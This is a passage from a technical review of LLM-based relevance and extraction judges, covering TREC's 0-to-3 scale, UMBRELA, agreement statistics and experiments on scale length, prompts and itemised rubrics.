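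## The 0-to-3 relevance scale in search evaluation

Search evaluation has far larger sets of human scores than the validation studies on extraction. In the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST, trained assessors label how well text passages answer search queries. Its Deep Learning Track used four levels, each with a written description, and researchers have since used language models to rescore thousands of those passages.

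A relevance judge compares a passage with a query, without a reference answer. If the query asks what dose the rats received, a passage with a tenfold error could get the top score, because the prompt doesn't include the true dose. These studies can show how consistently a judge applies four anchored levels, but not whether it detects a wrong value.

| Level | Label | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Perfectly relevant | Dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer |
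| 2 | Highly relevant | Has some answer, but it is unclear or buried in other material |
| 1 | Related | Seems related to the query but doesn't answer it |
| 0 | Irrelevant | Has nothing to do with the query |

The two scales also differ in what separates a 3 from a 2. A passage can drop to 2 on the relevance scale for including too much, whereas a candidate drops to 2 on the match scale for leaving something out.

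### UMBRELA

In *UMBRELA* (2024), Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues put these anchors into a prompt for GPT-4o. Their open-source tool reproduces a method that researchers at Microsoft's Bing published in *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023). They instruct the judge to consider what the searcher wants, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, and then to output a single score.

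The prompt also has a second set of rules that doesn't quite fit the anchors. One of these rules reserves a 3 for a passage that "only and entirely refers to the topic". If someone asks how long goldfish live, a passage entirely about goldfish that never mentions their lifespan is a 1 under the anchors but could be a 3 under this rule.

Upadhyay and colleagues used GPT-4o to rescore passages from the five tracks between 2019 and 2023. Kappa between GPT-4o and the assessors was 0.31 to 0.37 on four levels, and 0.42 to 0.50 when 0 was merged with 1 and 2 with 3. GPT-4o was worst at reproducing 2, the upper partial-credit level. It gave the same label to about 75% of the passages the assessors had scored 0, 50% of those scored 1, 30% of those scored 2 and 45% of those scored 3.

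Some of the human labels are doubtful too. For a query about the daily life of Thai people, an assessor gave a 3 to a passage on the design of the Thai flag, while GPT-4o gave it a 0. The researchers agreed with GPT-4o. But they looked for such cases among the largest disagreements, so their spot checks can't show how often the assessors were wrong overall.

### The LLMJudge collection

In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) released 42 sets of machine labels for 4,423 pairs of queries and passages from the 2023 track. Eight teams produced the labels with different models and prompts. The assessors had given 2,005 of the pairs a score of 0, 1,233 a score of 1, 808 a score of 2 and 377 a score of 3.

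The highest four-level kappa was only 0.286, from the UMBRELA prompt with GPT-4o. Rahmani and colleagues also give kappa for a yes-or-no split at each boundary. Together with the label counts, this is enough to work out how many passages the judge and the assessors put on opposite sides:

| Boundary | Kappa | Only the assessors scored above it | Only UMBRELA scored above it | Total on opposite sides |
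|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.416 | 814 | 484 | 1,298 (29%) |
| Between 1 and 2 | 0.399 | 640 | 312 | 952 (22%) |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0.315 | 264 | 136 | 400 (9%) |

UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed most often about whether a passage was irrelevant or related, although their scores for some of these passages differed by more than one level. A user who accepts everything at level 2 or above can ignore confusion between 0 and 1, but the two often disagreed at that threshold too (second row). UMBRELA scored 857 passages 2 or 3, and the assessors agreed on 545 of them (64%). It missed 640 of the 1,185 passages that the assessors scored 2 or 3.

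In 40 of the 42 sets, kappa was lowest at the top boundary. For UMBRELA, the drop mostly reflects how rare perfect passages are, rather than a particular weakness at recognising them. If the judge's and the assessors' impressions are normally distributed and equally noisy at every level, a kappa of 0.399 at the middle boundary implies about 0.32 at the top one, almost exactly what UMBRELA achieved. Its 3s are still a poor guide to individual passages, since the assessors also gave a 3 to only 113 of the 249 passages it scored 3.

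Three sets of labels from Llama 3 8B, made to test whether Bing's method could be reproduced, contain no 3s. GPT-4 with the Bing prompt gave the top score 746 times, about twice as often as the assessors did.

### Assessors and UMBRELA at TREC 2024

In 2024, the organisers of TREC's Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Track, which tests systems that find passages and write answers from them, used UMBRELA alongside NIST's assessors. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, list the four ways in which the organisers obtained labels:

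- UMBRELA labelled the passages alone.
- Assessors labelled them alone.
- UMBRELA filtered the passages, and assessors labelled those that remained.
- Assessors revised the labels that UMBRELA had assigned.

The assessors were stricter than UMBRELA. In the LLMJudge collection, UMBRELA with GPT-4o was stricter, with an average label of 0.72 compared with the assessors' 0.90. The model in the Bing study was also stricter with one of its prompts, labelling 44% of documents not relevant, compared with 33% for TREC's assessors. A judge's severity relative to people therefore depends on the people and the material as well as on the judge, so a correction estimated on one dataset could make the scores worse on another.

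In the fourth condition, the assessors saw the model's label before choosing their own. Someone who would have given a passage a 2 may leave a suggested 3 in place, because the passage does contain the answer and they would need a reason to change the label. This pull towards a first suggestion, called anchoring, is likely to be strongest between neighbouring levels, where both labels are defensible. It makes agreement between the revised labels and the model's labels poor evidence that the model was right.

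The organisers found that neither form of assistance brought the ranking of systems closer to the fully manual one, and concluded that involving people in this way had no obvious benefit. Anchoring could have contributed, because if assessors leave most suggested labels unchanged, their revised labels will rank systems much as UMBRELA's own labels do. Showing assessors some deliberately wrong labels and counting how many they correct would help test this.

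### Why rankings can agree when labels don't

TREC uses labels mainly to rank search systems. A common measure, nDCG, adds up the labels of the passages that a system returns, gives more weight to those near the top of its list, and divides the total by the best one possible. Kendall's tau then compares two rankings of the same systems. Without ties, it is

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite order)

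At TREC 2024, tau between the manual and automatic rankings was 0.89, which means that about one pair of systems in 18 was ordered differently. In the LLMJudge collection, tau ranged from 0.83 to 0.95, although kappa was never above 0.29. The labels that agree best with people on individual passages aren't necessarily the best ones for ranking systems. The set of labels with the highest tau (0.952) had a kappa of 0.176, while the set with the highest kappa had a tau of 0.901.

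Averaging explains most of this. Suppose two systems each return ten different passages for each of 25 queries, and the judge's labels have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.9 levels. With 250 passages per system, the errors mostly cancel, and the difference between the two average labels has a standard error of 0.9 × √(2 ÷ 250) = 0.08. The judge will almost never rank the systems in the wrong order if the true difference is half a level, but it will about 27% of the time if the difference is 0.05 levels.

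Tau calculated over all systems hides this problem when some are much worse than the rest, because every judge can tell those apart from the good ones. When Clarke and Dietz looked only at the 20 best systems at TREC 2024, tau fell from 0.89 to 0.51, so the automatic and manual rankings disagreed on 24% of the pairs. The system ranked first under automatic assessment was fifth under manual assessment. Similarly, a high correlation across good and bad extraction pipelines is little help to a team choosing between its two best.

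Averaging also can't remove errors that favour one kind of system, however many passages the judge scores.

### Clarke and Dietz's objection

The 2024 organisers concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for comparing whole systems. Clarke and Dietz disagree, partly because of the rankings at the top and partly because they see no fundamental difference between an LLM judge and a search system that uses a language model to sort its results. Both predict how relevant a passage is, so a system can raise its score by copying the judge.

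The WaterlooClarke team built a system to test this. It pooled passages from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had GPT-4o compare the best ones to rank them. The system came fifth under automatic assessment and 28th under manual assessment.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They re-sorted each system's passages by UMBRELA's labels and scored the results once with those labels and once with human ones. The re-sorting improved the human-based scores, so UMBRELA is a useful ranking method. But among the top 60 systems, tau between the two assessments fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human labels. Using identical labels for sorting and scoring is an extreme case, and scoring with a different judge would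 probably inflate the scores less.

Soboroff (2025), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that using a model to write the relevance labels limits how high a search system can score. If the system recognises a relevant passage that the model misses, the evaluation counts that passage as an error.

This concern predates UMBRELA. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 agreed with assessors on 90% of the documents they judged irrelevant but only 50% of those they judged relevant. According to Clarke and Dietz, the same study found a tau of 0.86 for rankings on another dataset and still argued against abandoning human assessment.

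In extraction, a reference written by people removes part of the circularity problem, because the judge no longer decides what the right answer is. Some risk remains if the pipeline uses the judge to choose among candidates before the final scoring, because it will tend to choose the ones the judge overrates.

The organisers have responded mainly through their later work. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes combining labels from several families of models, which makes it harder to exploit any one judge. It compares the results with human labels for 22 of the 105 queries and calls automatic assessment a "reliable run-level surrogate", meaning that it can replace human assessment when comparing whole systems, though it was less reliable for single queries.

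Their own tables show the same weakness that Clarke and Dietz found. By nDCG over the first 30 passages, the manual and automatic rankings have the same top ten systems, with the top two in the same order. But the rankings disagree on 11 of the 45 pairs among these ten, for a tau of 0.51.

Human rankings of the best systems are uncertain too. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that assessors labelled only 27 queries in 2024 and that some of the differences could be noise. Two independent panels of assessors might also rank the best systems differently, and without comparing such panels it is hard to tell how bad a tau of 0.51 is. The circularity argument doesn't depend on that tau, because the score inflation in the simulation is far too large to be noise.

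### Replications with newer models

In *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) ran the UMBRELA prompt with four other models on the LLMJudge passages. The GPT-4o figures below come from Rahmani and colleagues, who used the same passages.

| Model with the UMBRELA prompt | Kappa, four levels | Kappa, two levels | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.286 | 0.399 | 0.901 |
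| DeepSeek V3 | 0.262 | 0.371 | 0.929 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.233 | 0.391 | 0.946 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.187 | 0.315 | 0.931 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.062 | 0.209 | 0.868 |

FLAN-T5-large, a very small model, ranks the systems nearly as well as GPT-4o, although its four-level kappa is less than a quarter as high. The two-level kappas are higher, probably because merging the levels removes every disagreement between 0 and 1 and between 2 and 3. Farzi and Dietz attribute the increase to more chance agreement, but kappa already corrects for chance.

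*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on passages from 2019 and 2020. On the four-level scale, the models scored 45% to 67% of passages higher than the assessors did, and only 5% to 12% lower. They often gave irrelevant passages a 1 or a 2, but rarely a 3. Agreement with the assessors, measured by kappa, was between 0.09 and 0.24 on the four-level scale, and between 0.16 and 0.42 when the researchers asked for a yes-or-no verdict instead.

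Yu and colleagues also had each model choose the better of two passages, then repeated the question with the passages in the opposite order. The two answers contradicted each other for 24% to 45% of pairs. When a model's answers agreed, they matched the assessors' preference at least 85% of the time. The models therefore failed to distinguish the passages much more often than they consistently chose the worse one. All four models have eight billion parameters or fewer, so these results may not apply to the strongest current models.

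TREC 2025 included newer models but changed the scale. Its assessors divided each long query into subtopics and scored each passage from 0 to 4, mostly by how many subtopics it covered. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest kappa with the assessors, 0.21, and a GPT-5 run had 0.10. TREC's 2025 submission pages *gemini_2_5_pro*, *gpt_4-1* and *ensemble_umbrela1* describe three other runs as UMBRELA with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an UMBRELA variant with GPT-4.1, and a majority vote over several variants. Their kappas were 0.15, 0.15 and 0.18, respectively.

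These low figures don't mean that newer models are worse judges than GPT-4o, because the scale has five levels, the queries are more complicated, and the organisers' prompt doesn't match the assessors' rules. Under the prompt, the judge must take off one or two levels for irrelevant material, while the assessors count only the subtopics covered, so even a judge that read perfectly would disagree with them.

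Another part of the 2025 track is closer to scoring extractions because the judge compares two texts. GPT-OSS 120B and the assessors decided whether a cited passage supported a sentence fully (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). Every system's average was at least as high with the model as with the assessors, but the increase varied widely. One system rose from 0.57 to 0.63 and another from 0.49 to 0.80, which reversed their order. A fixed adjustment for the model's leniency could not correct both averages. Upadhyay and colleagues still consider the model a reliable substitute for the assessors when ranking systems overall.

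UMBRELA is still used as a baseline. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) compares other judges against its default configuration. To save money, that study gave its judges summaries of about 80 tokens instead of whole documents, although Yu and colleagues found that summarising a passage consistently lowered its labels. The choice of ranking measure also matters. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites work on Portuguese collections in which machine labels gave similar rankings by nDCG, but not by precision or recall over the first ten results.

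Both sides of the dispute still use human labels but disagree about their purpose. The TREC organisers use them to check automatic rankings on a sample of queries. Clarke and Dietz, who last revised their paper in January 2026, want human labels to remain the standard for any claim that a new system beats the best existing ones.

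## Experiments that change the scale, the prompt or the unit being scored

When TREC moved from four levels to five in 2025, it also changed the queries and the assessors' rules, so the year's low kappas are weak evidence about the effect of the extra level. An experiment can isolate such an effect by having the same judges rescore the same items with one part of the set-up changed each time. It can also show whether a judge stays equally consistent when given more levels, an assumption of Samejima's proof. The main experiments cover several scales, prompts and ways of splitting an answer into parts, but none includes a 0-to-3 match scale.

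### Three numeric ranges

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six datasets, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. For each item, they averaged the students' scores and the models' scores separately. They then compared the two sets of averages using the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation.

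| Dataset | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| General requests | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Agreement was highest on the 0-to-5 scale overall and on four of the six datasets. The paper calls 0 to 10 "consistently the weakest choice", but that scale did best on general requests. The 0-to-100 scale gave the highest agreement on sentence similarity, which is the task closest to match scoring because the rater compares two texts.

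These differences are small for the size of the samples. With two sets of scores, the standard error of this coefficient is roughly

(1 − ICC²) ÷ √(n − 1)

where ICC is the intraclass correlation and n the number of items. That gives about 0.02 for all 150 items and 0.04 for the 25 sentence pairs. Some of the error cancels when the same items appear on every scale, but the gap of 0.013 between 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 is still too small to settle which is better.

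The choice of model and temperature affected agreement more than the range of the scale did. On the 0-to-5 scale, GPT-4o's agreement with the students was 0.816 and Mistral 7B's was 0.596. Lowering Gemini 2.5 Flash's temperature from 1 to 0.7 reduced its agreement on the 0-to-100 scale from 0.784 to 0.704, a larger difference than that between the best and worst scales in the pooled results.

The study also didn't test the effect of the number of levels, because students and models could give fractional scores on every scale. A rater could answer 3.7 out of 5, so the 0-to-5 scale was not necessarily coarser than the others. The prompt for sentence similarity had no anchors either, and it listed word choice and sentence structure as things to consider, which a match score should ignore if the meaning is the same. The results therefore suggest that people and models score slightly more alike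 on a 0-to-5 scale, but don't support replacing a fine scale with a few whole-number levels.

The researchers' error analysis is more useful for extraction. On all three scales, the judges and the students typically disagreed most when the right score depended on a single factual claim or a niche detail. An extraction with one wrong dose is that kind of item, so changing the range is unlikely to resolve disagreement about its score.

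### Whole numbers against a human average

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared coarse scales with fine ones. They tested ten recent models with every combination of four scales and three levels of prompt detail, for 120 versions of the judge. Each version rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521. Two scales, 1 to 7 and −3 to 3, allowed seven whole numbers. The other two ran from 0 to 1 with decimals and from 0 to 100 in whole numbers.

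The researchers converted all the scores to the 1-to-7 range and compared them with the average rating from 10 to 15 people. The mean absolute error averaged 0.44 points for the two finer scales (0.44 for 0-to-1 and 0.43 for 0-to-100) and 0.55 for the two coarser ones (0.51 for 1-to-7 and 0.58 for −3-to-3).

But the design of this comparison penalizes coarse scales. If ten people's ratings average 4.4, a judge limited to whole numbers can get no closer than 4, while a judge using the 0-to-100 scale can give a score that converts to almost exactly 4.4. Even a perfect judge using the 1-to-7 scale would be off by about a quarter of a point on average.

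We can estimate how much of the difference comes from rounding alone by assuming that a judge's underlying score for each item is the same on every scale, with normally distributed errors, and is rounded to the nearest permitted score. In the next table, we use the observed error on the 0-to-100 scale to predict the error on coarser scales. The last column is for four levels evenly spaced over the same range, which the study did not test.

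| Task | 0 to 100, observed | 1 to 7, predicted | 1 to 7, observed | Four levels, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Rounding explains essentially all of the difference for sentiment and most of it for toxicity. The finer scale recorded the judges' assessments more precisely, but there is little sign that it improved them. A 0-to-3 scale would look much worse than either of these scales by the same measure, even with an equally good judge.

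Rounding to whole numbers is a drawback when a team wants to estimate the average of several experts' ratings. It isn't when the team wants the judge to reproduce one agreed human label from 0 to 3 for each extraction, because those labels are already whole numbers.

The −3-to-3 scale has as many levels as the 1-to-7 scale, so rounding can't explain why it did worse. Judges using it overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they read 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Longer prompts that defined the levels reduced the problem. A match scale with negative scores for contradictions would also need defined levels, so that judges give 0 for missing information and not for a mediocre candidate.

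The best judge also changed with the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three models for sentiment on the seven-level scales but came eighth to tenth on the 0-to-100 scale. A team that chooses a judge based on one scale should therefore validate it again before using it on another scale.

Li and colleagues found better agreement on a 0-to-5 scale, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a larger error on a scale of seven whole numbers than on one of 101. These results can both be true because the experiments changed different things. Li and colleagues changed the upper limit and let raters use fractions, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff's coarse scales forced the judge to round. The students in Li and colleagues' study also used the same scale as the models each time, so a change in the students' scoring could raise or lower agreement. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, people always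 rated from 1 to 7 and only the judge's scale changed.

### Fewer levels and exact agreement

Measures of exact agreement have the opposite bias, towards coarse scales. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested scales of five to ten levels before choosing one for its benchmark, which measures whether a chatbot's stored memories of a user distort its answers. Three judges scored 30 samples with each scale.

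| Levels | Exact agreement | Normalised variance between judges |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0% | 0.073 |
| 6 | 34.5% | 0.095 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 0.080 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 0.113 |
| 9 | 6.7% | 0.096 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.088 |

The researchers chose five levels because that version had the highest exact agreement and the lowest variance. The test is too small to separate neighbouring versions, since five and seven levels differed in exact agreement by two samples. The researchers also compared the judges only with one another, so the test can't show which scale brought them closest to people's scores.

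Exact agreement tends to rise when a scale has fewer levels, even if the judges are no better at scoring. Suppose two judges score from 0 to 7 and always differ by one level, so they never agree exactly. Merging the levels in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on) turns four of the seven possible neighbouring pairs into matches. If all seven are equally common, exact agreement rises from 0% to 57%. Merging can never turn a match into a disagreement, and a scale with a single level would have perfect agreement. Changing the scale that judges use may also change how they score, but this effect is always present.

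In the same study, the judge chosen to score useful recall of memories on a three-level scale gave the same score as the median human rater in 80% of 40 samples. On the five-level scale for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), exact agreement with people was only 54% in a later check of 50 samples. Yet quadratic-weighted kappa was higher on the five-level scale, at 0.73 compared with 0.62 on the three-level one. The tasks differ, so this isn't a clean test of scale length, but someone who looked only at exact agreement would rank the two in the wrong order.

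Pulipaka and colleagues also reduced the five-level scores to yes or no, counting 3 or above as a failure for both the judge and the human rater. Kappa fell from 0.73 to 0.54 for sycophancy and from 0.63 to 0.57 for memories that intruded on unrelated topics. Both falls are much smaller than the one from 0.694 to 0.292 in *RECITE*, where the judge gave its yes-or-no verdict separately. This fits the explanation that *RECITE*'s judge and experts drew the line in different places.

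### More detailed prompts

A more detailed prompt can change which mistakes a judge makes without making it more accurate. In a separate part of their study, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave judges 600 exam questions, each with an answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the correct reference answer, and asked them to mark Gemini's answer correct or incorrect. They again used ten models and three prompts, and ran each model at two levels of reasoning effort, so each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts. Reasoning effort made no difference to accuracy.

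The headline result is that false acceptances fell from 81.3% of all errors with the basic prompt to 52.4% with the most detailed one. Converting the percentages into counts gives a fuller picture:

| Prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 330 | 76 | 96.6% |
| Short, with examples | 283 | 103 | 96.8% |
| Long, with rules and examples | 249 | 226 | 96.0% |

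The long prompt made the judges stricter. It prevented 81 false acceptances but added 150 false rejections of answers that the study counts as correct.

Some of those rejections may be defensible, however. Under the long prompt, the judge must reject an answer with a critical error in its reasoning, even when the final result matches the reference. The researchers also had no independent label for most questions. If at least 90% of the 60 versions of the judge agreed, they treated the majority verdict as correct. Of the 150 additional rejections, 125 were for questions labelled this way, by a majority that mostly used the shorter prompts.

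On the 47 questions the researchers resolved by hand, accuracy rose from 61.8% with the basic prompt to 66.3% with the long one, but the effect of prompt detail on these questions was not statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that adding rules changes how strictly a judge scores. Scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable, even if the scale is still 0 to 3.

Rules about observable facts may help judges agree. *LH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that turn designs into code, compared two rubrics with five levels per criterion. The first used general labels from "Inadequate" to "Expert". The second tied the boundaries between levels to events that a judge could find in the agent's record, such as whether it created one file before another. Average variance between judges fell from 0.25 to 0.10. But domain experts wrote the second rubric, which had four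 criteria, while a language model wrote the first, which had eight, so we can't tell how much the boundaries contributed. The equivalent change on a match scale would be to replace "captures the main idea" with "gives the correct dose and species".

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which five judges scored summaries, medical answers and dialogue using an original rubric, a clarified one and, as a control, one with a random clause added. The clarifications, written without using human labels, made the judges agree more with one another but no more with people. This could happen if a clarification resolves an ambiguity differently from the way people would. For example, a new rule that "by mouth" earns a 2 when the reference is "oral gavage" would make the judges agree more, but if toxicologists would give it a 1, the judges would all score it too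 high.

Examples can show a judge what human raters meant by their scores. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested this on school essays that people had already scored. Two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, scored aspects such as organisation and word choice, each in a separate request. Adding background information and three scored essays (one good, one average and one poor) to the prompt improved GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau, for all 13 combinations of essay topic and aspect. For word choice on one topic, it rose from 0.452 to 0.554.

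The same additions made Llama significantly worse on three of the five aspects for that topic, including word choice, where its tau fell from 0.547 to 0.507. When GPT-4o gave each essay a single overall score, using three examples instead of the original 10 to 18 lowered tau from 0.437 to 0.387 on one topic but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on another. Only the first topic's examples included explanations, so the explanations may have mattered more than the number of examples.

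Whether a judge gives its verdict before or after its explanation can change the verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two fairly small judges both ways in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. When the verdict came first, the judges were more likely to mark a met criterion as met, but less likely to mark an unmet one as unmet. Adding "explain your reasoning first" to a match prompt could therefore change the scores as well as the format.

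### One grade or many small verdicts

A different approach keeps the scale simple but has the judge check each fact separately instead of giving the whole sentence one score, such as a 2. Five equally important yes-or-no items give six possible totals, compared with four levels on the match scale, and allowing half credit on each item gives 11. The individual verdicts also show which fact was missing.

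Huynh and colleagues compare the two approaches on the same material in the instruction-following part of their study. Three experts had given each of 250 model outputs an overall score from 1 to 5 and had also answered yes-or-no questions about whether it followed each part of the instruction. The judges did the same, answering the questions once in separate requests and once all together. The table gives Kendall's tau between the judge and the experts when both used the same kind of rubric.

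| Judge | One score from 1 to 5 | Yes or no, separate requests | Yes or no, one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.470 | 0.445 | 0.166 |

Breaking the task into simple questions did not improve agreement here. A person may care much more about one part of an instruction than another, so the two kinds of score measure slightly different things, and the table doesn't show which method is more accurate. The sharp drop in the last column is easier to interpret, because judges that answered all the questions at once said yes far too often, and their scores lost most of the useful information.

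Scoring all the aspects in one request did less damage on the essays. GPT-4o's tau for content on one topic was higher with the combined request, at 0.652 against 0.610 with separate requests. The risk depends on the task, so a team that combines requests to save money should first compare the two methods on a sample.

Zhang and colleagues compared yes-or-no verdicts with scores from 0 to 10 on individual criteria. They used answers to medical and scientific questions, each with its own weighted list of criteria. Scores from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties between answers to the same question in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject, and were more repeatable in seven of them.

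The finer 0-to-10 scale was less accurate in all four settings with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS 20B, but more accurate in three of the four with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy here means agreement with a majority vote of three larger models, not with people, so the results can't show which format a human expert would endorse. They do show that a judge can repeatably separate more answers without placing them on the correct side of the cutoff more often.

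The extra distinctions were useful when the researchers used the scores to train other models. Ratings from 0 to 10 gave better results in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge. This kind of training compares several answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing when they all have the same score. Ties are also a problem for a team choosing the best of several extractions, but not for one checking whether a dose is right.

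An LLM judge can give very consistent verdicts on small rubric items. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 checked 30 answers against their rubrics five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 items. In a separate test, three different judge models also agreed substantially on individual items. Neither result shows that the verdicts are right. The researchers attribute the agreement between models to their rule that each item should test one thing and make sense on its own, but confirming this would require a comparison with longer, compound items.

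### Partial credit within weighted items

Items can also carry different weights and allow partial credit. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, use a language model to split a reference answer into points and mark each one as critical (weight 3), moderate (2) or minor (1). The judge gives a candidate 1 for a point it fully covers, 0.5 for one it partly covers and 0 otherwise. The main score is

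alignment = sum of (weight × credit) ÷ sum of the weights

A second score measures contradictions:

conflict = sum of the weights of contradicted points ÷ sum of all weights

This method separates errors in the gavage sentence that a single score would combine. Suppose the dose has a weight of 3, species and route 2 each, and frequency and duration 1 each, for a total of 9. A candidate that omits only the duration has an alignment of 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89. One that omits only the dose has an alignment of 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67 and a conflict score of 0. One with a tenfold dose error has the same alignment, but its conflict score is 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33. GAMUT, the photograph benchmark, combines coverage and contradiction into one number, so its users have to accept a fixed penalty. With two numbers, a toxicologist can reject any record whose conflict score isn't zero.

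Yu and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with long answers by measuring the rank correlation between its scores and a ranking of the answers by quality. The correlation averaged 0.58 for the alignment score, 0.41 for a single three-level grade and 0.40 for a single five-level grade. The alignment score beat the three-level grade on all ten tasks and the five-level grade on nine.

A checklist of yes-or-no questions averaged only 0.23, so splitting up the task was not enough. The checklist was written from the user's question, without the reference answer. An extraction checklist written from the field name "dosing" might ask only whether the candidate gives a dose, and an incorrect dose of 100 mg/kg would pass, so the items have to contain the correct values.

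In an additional test on three of the tasks, the researchers reduced each method's scores to two levels and measured the rank correlation again. This test provides the most direct evidence on partial credit in any of these experiments.

| Task | Single three-level grade | Same grade, two levels | Weighted points with half credit | Same points, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on finance | 0.340 | 0.092 | 0.545 | 0.482 |
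| Meeting summaries | 0.348 | 0.210 | 0.582 | 0.554 |
| Questions on several documents | 0.320 | 0.101 | 0.338 | 0.249 |

Without the middle level, the single grade lost between 40% and 73% of its correlation, but the weighted points lost only 5% to 26%. This would be expected if most partial credit comes from answers that get some facts right and others wrong. A judge giving a single grade then has to mark such an answer as good or bad, but a judge scoring a list of facts can give it four points out of five without using half marks. Partial credit therefore matters much more when grading a whole sentence than when grading a single fact.

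The test favours the new method in one respect. According to the abstract, the method correlates better with human annotations, but the quality rankings in these tests came from GPT-4o. The researchers also used GPT-4o to help write the points and to score the answers. They then selected answers that were far apart in the ranking, which makes the task easier. The advantage of weighted points may be smaller with human rankings and with answers of similar quality.

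### What a list of facts can miss

A list written from the reference measures recall, meaning how many of the reference facts the candidate contains. If the candidate wrongly adds that the rats were pregnant, no item on the list covers that claim. Finding such additions requires a second list, written from the candidate, which measures precision.

| Candidate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All five facts correct | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.00 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.00 |
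| Dose missing | 4 ÷ 4 = 1.00 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 |
| Dose ten times too high | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 |
| All five correct, plus a false claim of pregnancy | 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.00 |

Unlike a 0-to-3 score, the two figures separate omissions from false statements. But they depend on the reference being complete. If the rats were pregnant and the reference leaves that out, precision still falls to 0.83.

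Splitting a sentence can also destroy the links between its facts. Suppose a study gave rats 10 mg/kg and mice 100 mg/kg, and the model swaps the doses. A checklist with separate items for rats, mice, 10 mg/kg and 100 mg/kg would still give full marks, because all four appear in the answer. The item needs to link the animal to its dose, as in "rats received 10 mg/kg". This item is self-contained but is no longer a single fact, so the judge must again decide how to score it if only half is right.

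More items also create more chances for error. If a judge is right about each fact 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will pass all five facts in a perfect sentence only 77% of the time. The average over many sentences will be close to the truth, but automatically accepting only extractions scored as fully correct would send almost a quarter of the good ones for manual checking. The mistakes probably aren't independent, though. When GPT-4o scored the essays, its ratings of separate aspects agreed with its overall scores much more closely than people's aspect ratings agreed with people's overall scores, with a tau of 0.84 compared with 0.59 on one topic. Different people gave the two kinds of score, which explains some of the gap, but a general impression may also have influenced the judge's score on every item.

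Scoring 10,000 sentences takes 10,000 requests with a single grade, but 50,000 if five facts per sentence are judged separately, and someone must also write and check the lists of facts. Zhang and colleagues found that judging all the criteria in one request reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to judge that an answer met a criterion, especially for criteria early or in the middle of the list. GPT-OSS 20B's judgments changed much less, so using one request for all the criteria may be acceptable with a stronger judge.

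Itemising helps least with short fields. If the reference is "oral gavage" and the extracted value is "oral", the value can't be divided further, so someone still has to decide whether it gets no credit, half credit or full credit.

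## Audits of scored data: severity, bunching and ties

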